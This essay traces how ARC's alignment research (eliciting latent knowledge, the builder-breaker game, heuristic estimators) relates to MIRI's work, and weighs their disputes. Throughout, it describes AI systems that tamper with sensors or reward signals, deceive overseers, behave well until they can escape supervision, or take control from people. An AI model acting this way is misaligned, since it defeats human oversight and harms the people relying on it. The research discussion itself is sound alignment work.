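In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues wrote that readers who find the problem important should give "significant epistemic credit to researchers at MIRI", who had taken an interest in it long before ARC did. They had considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", after the older name for the problem of matching an AI's concepts to people's. After talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided their focus was different enough for a new name, which they also thought would mean more to people who work on machine learning.

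The earliest account they knew of was *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which de Blanc wrote at MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute. It describes an agent that has to maintain a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and its goal would then no longer refer to anything.

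The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the agent's model of physics changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on a signal may tamper with it. The owner of ARC's vault has the same problem, since the AI may tamper with the camera.

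De Blanc's solution was to translate between the two models. One translation, φ, turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or a mixture of several, so that the agent can apply its original goal to the result. A second translation goes from the old model to the new. Translating a state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. Computer scientists call this kind of match bisimulation. De Blanc's program searched for the two translations with the smallest total mismatch.

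He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translations from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and split the middle place about evenly between the old model's two middle places. De Blanc's figures give these results for a step to the right:

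| Starting place | Where the step leads | Chance the translated prediction gives to that place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 72% |
| 2 | 3 | 28% |
| 3 | 4 | 36% |
| 4 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |

The translation is only approximate in the middle, but it is exact at the right end, so the agent keeps its goal. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only on models with a finite number of states, and it would take too long on large ones.

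Christiano and colleagues think the method fails for much the same reason as their own penalties on the reporter. Suppose the corridor also has a cupboard with a picture of the right end on its wall. A step left from the cupboard leads to the fourth place, as it does from the real end, and a step right leads nowhere. The old model has no cupboard, so the translation that predicts best will treat the cupboard as the right end, and standing in it will satisfy the agent's goal. They add that this probably wouldn't surprise de Blanc, who had not claimed a solution for the worst case.

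Yudkowsky later described the same difficulty under the title "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". Suppose one person puts objects in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI is supposed to learn what a strawberry is, so that it can provide one. But it could instead learn the concept "whatever makes that person press the button". It might then make a plastic strawberry, or build a robot to press the button.

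The wrong concept may even fit the training data better. If the person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button for a scarf, a model that includes the person and the peel can explain the label, but nothing about strawberries can. Experiments don't help either, because each time the AI tries out a plastic strawberry that fools the person, the resulting button press supports the wrong concept.

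ARC regards this as essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator, a reporter that answers with what a person watching would believe. Yudkowsky was mostly worried about mistakes in the labels. ARC usually assumes the labels have no mistakes, and worries that a model of the person may be simpler than a translation of what the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues saw this difference as a disagreement about where to start on the same problem.

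Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI also looked for a way to give an AI goals about its environment, not just its observations. In one of their proposals, as the ELK report summarises it, the AI would learn a measure of distance between possible worlds. Worlds should change slowly over time, and nearby worlds should respond similarly to every input. A vault with a diamond and a vault with a picture of one look alike on camera, but they respond differently when someone reaches for the diamond, so they should be far apart. ARC sympathised with the intuition but couldn't turn it into a promising strategy. Sam Marks's entry in ARC's contest needed a similar measure, because he wanted to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed.

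ARC's narrow version of ELK leaves out borderline cases, such as whether someone who replaces a diamond's atoms one by one over many years has committed a robbery. Earlier discussions often included such cases because researchers wanted a translation that would still work if an AI pushed the world into unfamiliar states.

ARC also moved the problem into present-day machine learning. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, from a website where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, sets the task of designing a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program may use unlimited computing power, and the goal is precisely defined, since a carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four others. In ARC's version, gradient descent produces the model, and a solution may require only a little more computation than ordinary training. ARC's vault also contains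 a diamond, which may or may not refer to the older problem.

Christiano had already raised this point with Yudkowsky, in a written exchange about how to tell an AI what a strawberry is. He thought it would be hard to tell which problems were real without at least a rough model of the whole AI system. Yudkowsky answered that such questions have obvious formulations if computing power is unlimited, though he agreed that a separate goal is harder to identify in a modern neural network. The predictor and reporter are the kind of rough model Christiano had asked for. Even so, he and his colleagues described their focus on gradient descent as mostly a difference in framing.

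ARC's acknowledgement establishes that MIRI identified the problem first, but Christiano seems to have reached it largely through a different line of thought. According to the ELK report, he began by worrying that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with goals of its own. He wanted to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent itself. This led him to imitative generalization, and ontology identification turned out to be the most obvious obstacle. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described much of his progress over ten years as "rediscovering things that other people already knew". But he had discussed the strawberry with Yudkowsky, so he can't have rediscovered this problem entirely on his own.

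Ideas also went from Christiano to MIRI. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on the problem that Taylor and her colleagues had posed, refers readers to Christiano's posts on the difficulties of trusting a learned model of human judgement and of making a system that relies on it competitive with systems that plan ahead.

### The builder-breaker game

A note in the ELK report relates the game to Yudkowsky's 2015 Arbital article, *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*. He argues that an AI may behave well until it reaches a certain level of ability and then behave worse. In some cases the AI will not have intended this beforehand, so even a perfect view of its thoughts would give no warning. People therefore have to work out in advance what could go wrong, because an experiment might reveal it too late. ARC gives much the same reason for demanding a method that works in the worst case.

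ARC's method resembles Yudkowsky's text mostly in motive. The text contains no procedure for finding difficulties, and its section of examples is only a reminder to pick three. Yudkowsky was also trying to change what people believed. If enough respected researchers agreed on the most obvious difficulties, anyone who expected alignment to be easy would have to explain why those researchers were wrong. ARC's breaker instead helps the builder learn what the next strategy has to handle.

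Christiano and colleagues listed three differences between their approach and MIRI's. They care more about the daily process of research than about the philosophy behind it, they accept stranger counterexamples, and they don't claim that anyone has to work this way to align powerful AI. They want the builder-breaker game to do for their research what proof does for mathematics and experiment for the empirical sciences.

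A commenter on Yudkowsky's text complained that many of the difficulties had no explicit model behind them. For example, nobody had clearly described an AI with abilities that would make people's poor understanding of self-reference lead to catastrophe. Such a description would give a reason to think the problem mattered and help show exactly what the problem was. ARC's breaker has to provide this kind of description in every round.

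Yudkowsky's discussion of the strawberry is much closer to an actual builder-breaker round. He considers forbidding the AI to explain the labels in terms of the person who presses the button. A clever enough AI could get around this by learning an extremely complicated property of the object on the pedestal that in effect describes what would fool that person. He then considers limiting how complicated the concept of a strawberry may become once the AI has learned it well. ARC's penalties on the reporter are similar, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that Yudkowsky had gestured at some of these ideas more informally. They cited the strawberry discussion for the problem and possible solutions, not as a model for the game.

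Another possible source is what computer security experts call security mindset. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a security professional. Coral divides security mindset into two components and calls the easier one ordinary paranoia. Many programmers can imagine an adversary, but they may overestimate their safety because they don't realise they lack the harder one.

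A paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading an online shop's password file and puts a lock on it. A better design stores only scrambled versions of the passwords that are very hard to unscramble, so the shop depends much less on the lock. The argument that this design is safe covers many attacks at once, including some that nobody has thought of.

ARC's breaker practises ordinary paranoia, since the job is to imagine one failure after another. A commenter on *My research methodology* proposed five standards for alignment methods and thought that MIRI advocated the strictest, a written argument that nothing will go wrong. The commenter also saw some of that standard in Christiano's approach, but Christiano's reply didn't mention MIRI.

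As an example of a similar method that had worked, he chose theoretical computer science, particularly early cryptography. An early cryptographer might have worried about an army's code that always turns the same order into the same string of letters. An eavesdropper who can't read today's message may still notice that it matches one from the day before the last battle. The army can prevent this by adding random letters to each message, but information may still leak in other ways.

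In the 1980s cryptographers found a definition, semantic security, that covers all such leaks. It requires that an eavesdropper with limited computing time learn nothing from the coded text, apart from the message's length, that they couldn't have worked out without it. Christiano mentions two related examples. Researchers studying interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another by answering questions, had only an intuitive idea of "cheating" at first. Zero-knowledge proofs, in which the questioner should learn nothing except that the claim is true, needed a definition of "learning".

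Interactive proofs also appear in the game itself. Christiano and colleagues compare their penalty for inconsistent answers to an interactive proof with several provers who can't talk to each other. Detectives use a similar method when they question two suspects in separate rooms. A single suspect can work out the most convincing answer to each question as it comes, but two suspects need a story that stays consistent whatever each is asked. Preparing such a story can take more than exponential time, so honesty becomes the best policy for a much wider range of questions.

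Christiano's doctorate in learning theory, which he finished in 2017 (Filan, 2021), trained him for this. Classic results in that field are worst-case guarantees that a learner will do well after enough examples, whatever process the examples come from. But he went to most of his MIRI workshops before he finished the doctorate, so we can't separate the two influences by their dates.

He also doesn't claim that the game came from computer science. He offers cryptography only as a parallel, and he admits that most theorists move on to exact definitions much sooner than he does. Neither his post nor the ELK report's account of the rules mentions where the game came from. A remark in an interview or a talk could still settle the question.

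MIRI may have influenced the builder-breaker method, but this is unsupported. The week of failed versions at the 2012 workshop resembles the builder-breaker game, but so does much ordinary mathematics, where people alternate between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. One of Christiano's readers compared the game to counterexample-guided search, a standard tool in research on programming languages. Christiano may have learned such a common method from several places, or arrived at it himself.

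### The mathematics

Christiano kept developing the mathematics of the first workshop for at least a year. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, asked MIRI's leaders what Christiano was doing. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied that he was still working on probabilistic metamathematics, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. Christiano's 2014 report on reasoners with limited time dealt with the same situation as ARC's heuristic estimators, which put a number on a quantity that nobody has time to calculate exactly.

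In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction*, MIRI's main result on this question. Christiano was not a co-author. A logical inductor works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A reliable but slow program keeps producing new proofs, which gradually settle more of the bets. The traders are all the programs that can compute in a reasonable time what to buy or sell at any given prices. The market meets MIRI's standard if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

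For example, suppose that every day the market opens a bet that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7, and always prices it at 15 cents. If the digits behave as if they were random, a trader who sells one share a day will take in $1,500 over 10,000 days and pay out about $1,000. The profit of about $500 will keep growing for as long as the price stays at 15 cents. The market has to prevent such unlimited profits, so the price must move towards 10 cents, even if nobody supplies a reason why a tenth of the digits should be 7s.

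The algorithm that sets the prices combines the traders into one large firm. It adds traders over time and gives later ones smaller budgets, so the total budget stays limited. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if every trader changes its orders gradually as the prices change.

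Christiano's group had used a closely related theorem in 2012, and the market handles self-reference in much the same way. Suppose the market opens a bet each day on the statement "today's price for this statement is below 30 cents". Traders would buy if the price were well below 30 cents, because the statement would be true, and sell if it were well above. Over time the price approaches 30 cents, which matches the probability that the 2013 draft gave to a similar sentence. These prices, unlike the probabilities in the draft, can be computed by a program, though far too slowly for practical use.

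A logical inductor and a heuristic estimator can both assign numbers to unsettled mathematical questions, but the inductor learns from results and the estimator from arguments. Suppose a logical inductor's market began with the uncorrected estimate of 6,247 twin prime pairs below a million. Pairs would keep turning up about a third more often than the prices implied, and traders would profit from the gap until the prices were right, even if no trader could explain it. A heuristic estimator would correct the estimate as soon as someone gave it the argument about remainders, without any counts of pairs.

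A logical inductor has no separate input for such an argument. Some of its traders can use the argument, but they start with small budgets and may have to win many bets before they can move the prices. ARC criticized logical induction for this delay in its 2022 paper on the presumption of independence.

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI proved that their algorithm meets its standard, while in 2022 ARC knew of no estimator that met all six of its conditions. But MIRI's guarantee applies only in the long run, so the market could still be badly wrong when someone needs the answer.

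ARC's interest in this kind of mathematics probably owes something to MIRI. Christiano had worked on the question there, and ARC discusses MIRI's answer to it. Christiano and colleagues wrote in the ELK report that their search for "reasons" would probably run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had studied for many years. They hoped that having a specific use in mind, telling an honest reporter from a dishonest one, would give them a new way to approach those problems. There is much less evidence that the estimator itself came from MIRI. Number theorists have long used the presumption of independence, and the idea of giving a program an argument to check comes from formal proof.

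ARC has since moved further from logical induction. Its mechanistic estimators must not rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whereas a trader in MIRI's market can profit from that assumption. If a program outputs 1 on thousands of inputs in a row, traders who bet on another 1 will keep winning, and the price will approach $1. If the program is a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape supervision, traders who bet on its good behaviour will lose money only after it has taken that chance.

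## Where did ARC break with MIRI, and who had the better reasons?

Christiano broke with MIRI's approach in November 2016, more than four years before he founded ARC, when he published an essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment. He argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on AI built with known machine-learning methods. The break was gradual. He attended another MIRI workshop a year later, and MIRI had also produced its own machine-learning agenda in 2016. That agenda, Taylor (2016), covered eight research areas and cited Christiano. Taylor also considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because an AI system doesn't know something it could find out, or hasn't thought of some strategy. ARC later rejected such solutions too.

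### The case for prosaic AI

Christiano used "prosaic AI" to mean a system that can do what people do and whose makers discovered nothing fundamentally new about intelligence while building it. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that people would build AI this way.

His example of the danger was an automated company trained to maximise its profit. It sells cheap widgets, but it also manipulates other companies and influences government policy. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control its computers, but once it is more powerful than them and the police, they can't make it do what they want. Nobody knows how to train a system to pursue people's wishes rather than a number that is easy to calculate.

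Christiano thought researchers could start on this problem at once, because building such systems would teach them little that they needed to know. Even if the right alignment method depended entirely on some unknown detail, the benefit of waiting to learn it would be limited. Suppose there are three possible designs for a neural network, each needing a completely different method, and developers have a 40% chance of using the most likely one. Researchers who start now on the method for that design have a 40% chance of doing useful work. If they waited until they knew the design, their work would be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as productive.

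He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years as if it came later. AI that came that soon would more likely be prosaic, because researchers would have had less time to discover anything else.

### What MIRI's researchers answered

Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. They expected that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply, and that anyone who built powerful AI before then would be in serious trouble.

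MIRI's researchers objected that machine learning lets people build things without resolving their own confusion. For example, a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might do it well, but nobody would have learned how to reason about unproven statements, because the method would be somewhere in the network's weights. MIRI wanted the kind of explanation that Shannon had made possible for chess.

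Christiano replied in his essay that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because you would have to rule out every method anyone might think of. If aligning prosaic AI was infeasible, he thought people urgently needed strong evidence of that, since they would then have to rely on agreements not to build such AI. Work on the problem would therefore be valuable even if MIRI was right.

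He also doubted that some of the problems MIRI worked on, such as decision theory, were part of the problem he wanted to solve. People help each other every day without an exact theory of ideal decisions, and an AI system might be able to help people without one too. But he did favour MIRI's kind of theory for one question: how rules of reasoning learned from quick feedback can still work where there is no feedback. Astronomers, for instance, make good predictions about galaxies that nobody will ever visit.

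Wei Dai thought both sides were too optimistic. He reasoned that a safe and efficient AI almost certainly exists among all possible programs, so he didn't expect anyone to find a fundamental reason why people can't build one. But it might take much longer to build than an unsafe one, for many messy reasons. Christiano was looking for either a solution or a clear obstacle, and Dai objected that Christiano might find neither. This describes the later history of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) quite well, since ARC has found no solution and nobody has shown that there isn't one.

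Ten years later, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the essay was a good description of AI in 2026. Before anyone invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, he had suggested that a large neural network might reproduce quick human thinking. Developers, he thought, might then connect it to memory and attention and train the whole system with reinforcement learning to think at a human level. He expects even smaller changes between today's AI and AI that is broadly superhuman.

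He is mostly proud of the essay, but thinks it focused too much on new methods and underrated scientific understanding. He now believes scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work.

Christiano was clearly right about what kind of AI people would build, and more right than he had claimed to be. His criticism of the essay brings him closer to MIRI, as does his current view that the alignment problem comes from people's inability to understand neural networks. But MIRI wanted to understand ideal reasoning before anyone built a powerful machine, while ARC wants to understand the particular network that gradient descent has produced. A theory of ideal reasoning wouldn't reveal whether a particular model lies; an explanation of that model might, but it would be little use for the next model unless ARC could produce such explanations automatically.

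### Should researchers start with concepts or with failures?

Yudkowsky defended MIRI's order of work in a dialogue about rockets. In an imaginary world, people want to reach the moon but have never worked out the laws of gravity. Mathematicians study how fast a cannonball would have to go to circle the earth, and a sceptic asks what this has to do with real rockets. The mathematicians answer that nobody yet understands the problem well enough to aim a rocket at all.

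ARC started from a specific failure and took up a concept only when the failure required it. In their work on ELK, Christiano and colleagues set aside several topics central to MIRI's work, including agency, decision theory and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). For example, the owner of a vault can ask whether a diamond is inside without deciding what it would mean for the AI to try to do something, or to lie, because the diamond's location is a fact about the world.

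Leaving these topics out makes the problem much more manageable, but it could also hide part of the difficulty. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares argued that most research proposals neglected what he called the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside the situations it was trained for, but that its alignment will not carry over equally well. ELK's reporter might then stop working just as the rest of the system became much more capable. For example, a model might work out a new branch of chemistry while running and store the results in a form that the reporter had never learned to read.

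Christiano replied that he could see only two things this might mean. One was that ELK might have no solution. The other was that a model can acquire knowledge by some process other than gradient descent, in which case the reporter has to be able to follow that process too. He found the discussion too vague to help him understand why ELK was hard, and said Soares could reasonably say the same about ARC's hopes of solving it. One commenter noticed that Christiano was asking for a concrete problem, while Soares and Yudkowsky were asking for a concrete solution.

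The builder-breaker game would have helped here by requiring Soares to describe what the model learned and why the reporter couldn't read it. The chemistry example is a start, and ARC has no answer to it. But it is an ordinary counterexample, which a researcher can describe without a theory of agency. MIRI's order of work would be better justified if such counterexamples kept depending on a concept nobody could define.

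### How much may safety cost?

Christiano wanted a safe method to be nearly as efficient as the unsafe one, but he set a lower bar for success than MIRI did. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI defines success as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wants only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built it. Those intelligences could then work on later problems.

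Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that the added difficulties of alignment would together take a careful project two years longer than a careless one. One of these difficulties is that people can test whether a program does what they want much more easily than whether it does nothing else. If they ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, the program might also make the computer's memory chips send out mobile phone signals. Running it on a thousand cubes and counting the solutions wouldn't reveal the signals. A careless project can train the AI on that count alone, while a careful one first has to find a way to detect everything the program shouldn't do.

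Yudkowsky guessed that building a safe version would take two years longer. A project delayed that long would lose to a rival six months behind, so both he and Christiano had reason to worry about competition. Christiano concluded that researchers should look for a safe method that adds little delay. That is a sensible research goal, but relying on it for policy is risky because the search may fail. Yudkowsky's estimate is a reason to stop the careless projects, though nobody has yet built a safe version to test it against.

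### Yudkowsky's critique of amplification

The Rubik's Cube example comes from a critique of Christiano's proposals that MIRI published in 2018, with his replies. Its main target was amplification, in which many copies of a fairly weak assistant work together on a problem that none could solve alone. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan, but he couldn't see any complete and consistent version of it that would work.

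He asked readers to imagine assistants who each work for only one day. They begin the morning knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that makes no sense without calculus. They could mechanically follow a program that none of them understood, much as a person who speaks no Chinese might use a rule book to write replies in Chinese. But their good intentions would then be useless, because none of them could tell whether the program was doing good or harm.

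Christiano agreed that a group of aligned assistants isn't automatically aligned. But he thought misalignment comes from some process that searches for results without regard to whether people want them, and he hoped to combine the assistants in a way that avoided any such search. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small steps, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

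Yudkowsky did see something new in the idea of copying people. A perfect copy of a good person would be as trustworthy as the original, so nobody would have to check its work for anything hidden in it. But imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. A person is cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly might therefore already be dangerously intelligent, and the plan would require such an AI from the start.

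Christiano replied that perfect imitation wasn't realistic and that his plan didn't depend on it. He relied on a smarter overseer who could see what a weaker model was thinking, and on methods for finding situations where a model would behave badly. If he came to believe that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky's doubts about amplification have held up fairly well. By 2021 Christiano had rejected it as a worst-case method for a similar reason: there might be no way to divide the work among the assistants. The overseer also has to find out what a weaker model knows, which is roughly the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). But these worst-case failures don't show that amplification would be useless with the models people actually train, and Christiano was right to want experiments to test whether it would be.

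### Is severe misalignment a strange failure?

In the original version of *My research methodology*, Christiano called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid. Yudkowsky found this bizarre and pointed out that they both agreed misalignment was the normal result of optimising strongly for almost anything. A newcomer might conclude that an AI trained to please human raters would be fine unless someone added unusual code to make it dangerous. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano was taking for granted methods nobody had invented yet.

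Christiano changed the sentence because two people had found it confusing, and he explained what he meant with a comparison to software. Suppose that unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger. This is normal in the sense that it will happen if the programmers take no precautions. It is also strange, because it is so different from what anyone wants an unzipping program to do that the programmers should be able to rule it out completely. Few failures differ so clearly from the intended result, and Christiano thought this gave people some hope of preventing misalignment even in the worst case, though he added that it didn't make misalignment easy to prevent.

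Another commenter argued that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but people who bet on real bridges falling down would lose money. Yudkowsky replied that this argument works only if someone can sketch a bridge that would stay up, and that no one could yet do this for AI.

Christiano thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky came more from his own belief that people might muddle through long enough for early AI systems to completely change the situation than from his greater hope for undiscovered methods. He estimated that this hope removed only 25–50% of the total risk. He had given AI Impacts a similar reason for optimism, saying that the future has several "saving throws", meaning that if one thing goes wrong, something else may still go right. He also thought that any particular problem was unlikely to reduce the value of the future by as much as 10%.

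Yudkowsky was right about the sentence, and his reply about bridges is hard to answer, because engineers' success with bridges is evidence about a field that already has working designs. But he was wrong if he thought the word "strange" showed where he and Christiano really disagreed. Christiano also expected naive methods to fail, and wrote that he spent a significant fraction of his time telling machine-learning researchers to worry more.

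### The two lists of 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone, and Christiano answered with a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control away from people. He also agreed that fixing each failure as it appears, the usual way of solving technical problems, might not work. Companies can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

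One disagreement was about how much people can learn before the first really dangerous try. Yudkowsky argued that this try has to succeed because failure would be fatal. Christiano agreed, but thought Yudkowsky often treated this as if it meant earlier experiments could teach nothing. Earlier experiments can still help, but how much depends on how similar they are to the dangerous case.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what evolution suggests for AI training. Evolution selected people for having many descendants, yet they invented contraception, so Yudkowsky saw little reason to expect that training would give an AI the goals its makers intended. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders choose deliberately. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least in familiar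 conditions. Yudkowsky called Christiano's post as a whole a solid contribution. But after he and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a reader complained that a whole chapter denied Christiano's conclusion and that MIRI didn't seem to have answered the point about breeding anywhere.

Breeding shows that deliberate selection can work better than evolution did. But a dog doesn't know that its breeder is choosing the friendliest puppies, while Christiano now writes that AI systems are fully aware that people are evaluating them. A model whose only goal was to be widely used would behave well in every test, and further training might make it smarter without correcting that goal. Christiano's 2026 view therefore weakens his 2022 argument, though it doesn't restore Yudkowsky's, since evolution didn't choose deliberately.

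### Can counterexamples take the place of experiments and proofs?

ARC hoped that counterexamples would keep its work rigorous, as proofs do in mathematics. But even a proof can leave the important question open, as happened with MIRI's work on logical induction. MIRI proved that logical induction meets the standard it had set, but the proof doesn't show that anyone will need a logical inductor to build a safe AI. Experiments do involve real models, but only ones that already exist.

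A counterexample always concerns a failure somebody would care about. But it is less reliable than a proof, as Rohin Shah's doubts showed, because the players have to judge whether it is plausible. The prize contest is mild evidence that other people can learn the game, because most entrants reached approaches that ARC had already considered. However, ARC also decided which counterexamples counted.

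Christiano never expected theoretical work alone to be enough. In 2021 he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that there were no big theoretical insights to find and that only practical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and practical work at the same time. But he doesn't now expect people to learn how to replace current methods by watching them fail. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get a reward is already doing something similar to one that tries to take over the US government, and he thinks a model would need only more intelligence to try the second.

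ARC's change of direction suggests that counterexamples weren't enough feedback. They could show that a method failed, but not whether the next one was closer to success. When ARC compares an estimate with random sampling, it gets an error it can measure and try to reduce. ARC took this standard from neither MIRI nor the builder-breaker game, and it is the closest ARC has come to the discipline it wanted.

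### Demski's version of the game

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, thought the two approaches could be combined. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* he adapts the game to what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means clarifying concepts until people can reason about them clearly. In his version, the builder and the breaker explore possible plans together. The breaker tries to keep them from accepting a bad plan, and the builder tries to keep them from rejecting a good one.

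A game begins with informal plans and objections. If the breaker can find only a small technical fault, the plan is promising enough to state more exactly. As the players try to do this, words such as "agent", "values" and "optimization" keep causing trouble, and Demski suggests that researchers should then try to clarify them. They then have a reason to study agency, because a plan for safe AI needs the concept. They are also less likely to solve a problem such as ontology identification in a form that doesn't fit with anything else.

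The builder aims for a safety argument that makes few assumptions, states them clearly and gives good reasons to believe each one. Demski also proposes a safety margin, the number of these assumptions that can fail before the argument does. Suppose there are three separate arguments for safety, one using assumptions A and B, another A and C, and the third B and C. The margin is one, because one argument still works if any single assumption is false, but none works if two are false.

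Demski also lets the builder claim only that a plan will probably work. If the plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, the breaker can object that all ten may land tails. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the builder could ignore the same objection. Under ARC's rules, the breaker would win in both cases, provided the all-tails scenario counted as plausible.

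An improbable counterexample can still matter if it suggests many more. If 200 independent kinds of failure each have a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 18%. Weighing counterexamples by their combined probability addresses a weakness in ARC's worst-case standard, which can reject a good method because of one extremely unlikely failure. But the players have to estimate these probabilities, and they often have no basis for doing so when the AI is more capable than any that exists.

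Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who comments as TurnTrout, objected that the game leads people to rule out one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny and contorted set of plans. His example was an AI that is rewarded when it approaches a diamond. The breaker says the AI may come to care about the reward instead, and the builder starts designing a complicated way to prevent this. Turner thought they should first find out when an AI would come to care about the reward. A newly trained model might know what a diamond is but not think in detail about its own training, so the early rewards might make it care about diamonds.

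Demski answered that the builder can make this argument or test it. He called the game a search in which a counterexample makes a plan look less promising but doesn't rule it out for good. Turner accepted that this could be productive and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it.

They still disagreed about experiments. Demski admitted he was biased against them, because he didn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's models to much more capable ones. He compared doing so to guessing what is over the next hill by looking only at this side. He also suspected that a large enough network would already contain some part that models the training process, and that training would have to weaken that part. Turner replied that this argument would rule out every possible way of training, and that he thought it was wrong.

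Turner's criticism applies more to ARC's original game than to Demski's. ARC gave up on methods because of models nobody had ever seen. Demski's version lets players keep such methods, but only if they remember to go back to them, which the rules don't require.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI had already begun to move away from published work on agent foundations by the time of Demski's post. Its new research in 2017 was secret by default, so outsiders couldn't judge it. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his work there only as thinking about various kinds of math and writing programs related to them.

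*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's account of MIRI's later turn from research to policy, reports that MIRI's leaders considered catastrophe about 99% likely. They wanted to stop all research on human-level AI. They knew this would probably fail, but they thought every other plan was even worse. The account adds that Christiano and Shah had thought about the strongest arguments for many years and still gave much lower estimates. Some former MIRI researchers have continued the theory elsewhere, as Demski and his colleagues did in their 2025 work on trust.

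The change supports Christiano on the order of work, since MIRI concluded that there wasn't enough time to understand intelligence first. But it doesn't show that people can do without that understanding. If they need it and can't get it soon, the only safe course is to wait, as MIRI now recommends. Christiano wrote in 2016 that people would have to rely on coordination if aligning prosaic AI was infeasible. He also asked for strong evidence of that, and MIRI has not produced any that persuades him.

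### What would settle the dispute?

ARC could best show that Christiano was right by automatically explaining a trained network and then predicting how it would behave in untested situations. Researchers would then have the kind of understanding that MIRI asked for, without a theory of ideal agents. If this worked for many networks, including some that had learned to deceive people, it would be hard to argue that anyone had needed to study decision theory first.

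A failure at ARC would be weaker evidence for MIRI, since another approach to neural networks might still succeed. MIRI would have a much stronger case if someone could describe a simple kind of model that no affordable training method can make honest, and explain why. Christiano has said since 2021 that he would welcome such a result. MIRI's theory would also gain support if ARC's estimates worked but people couldn't use them safely until someone had defined agency or corrigibility. This is plausible, since ARC lacks a complete account of how to refer to the causes of what people observe.

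An AI takeover might do little to settle the dispute between ARC and MIRI. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle, but that an AI may take over anyway because developers use them badly. Such a takeover would confirm MIRI's warnings about the danger, but not its claim that people first needed a deeper theory of intelligence.
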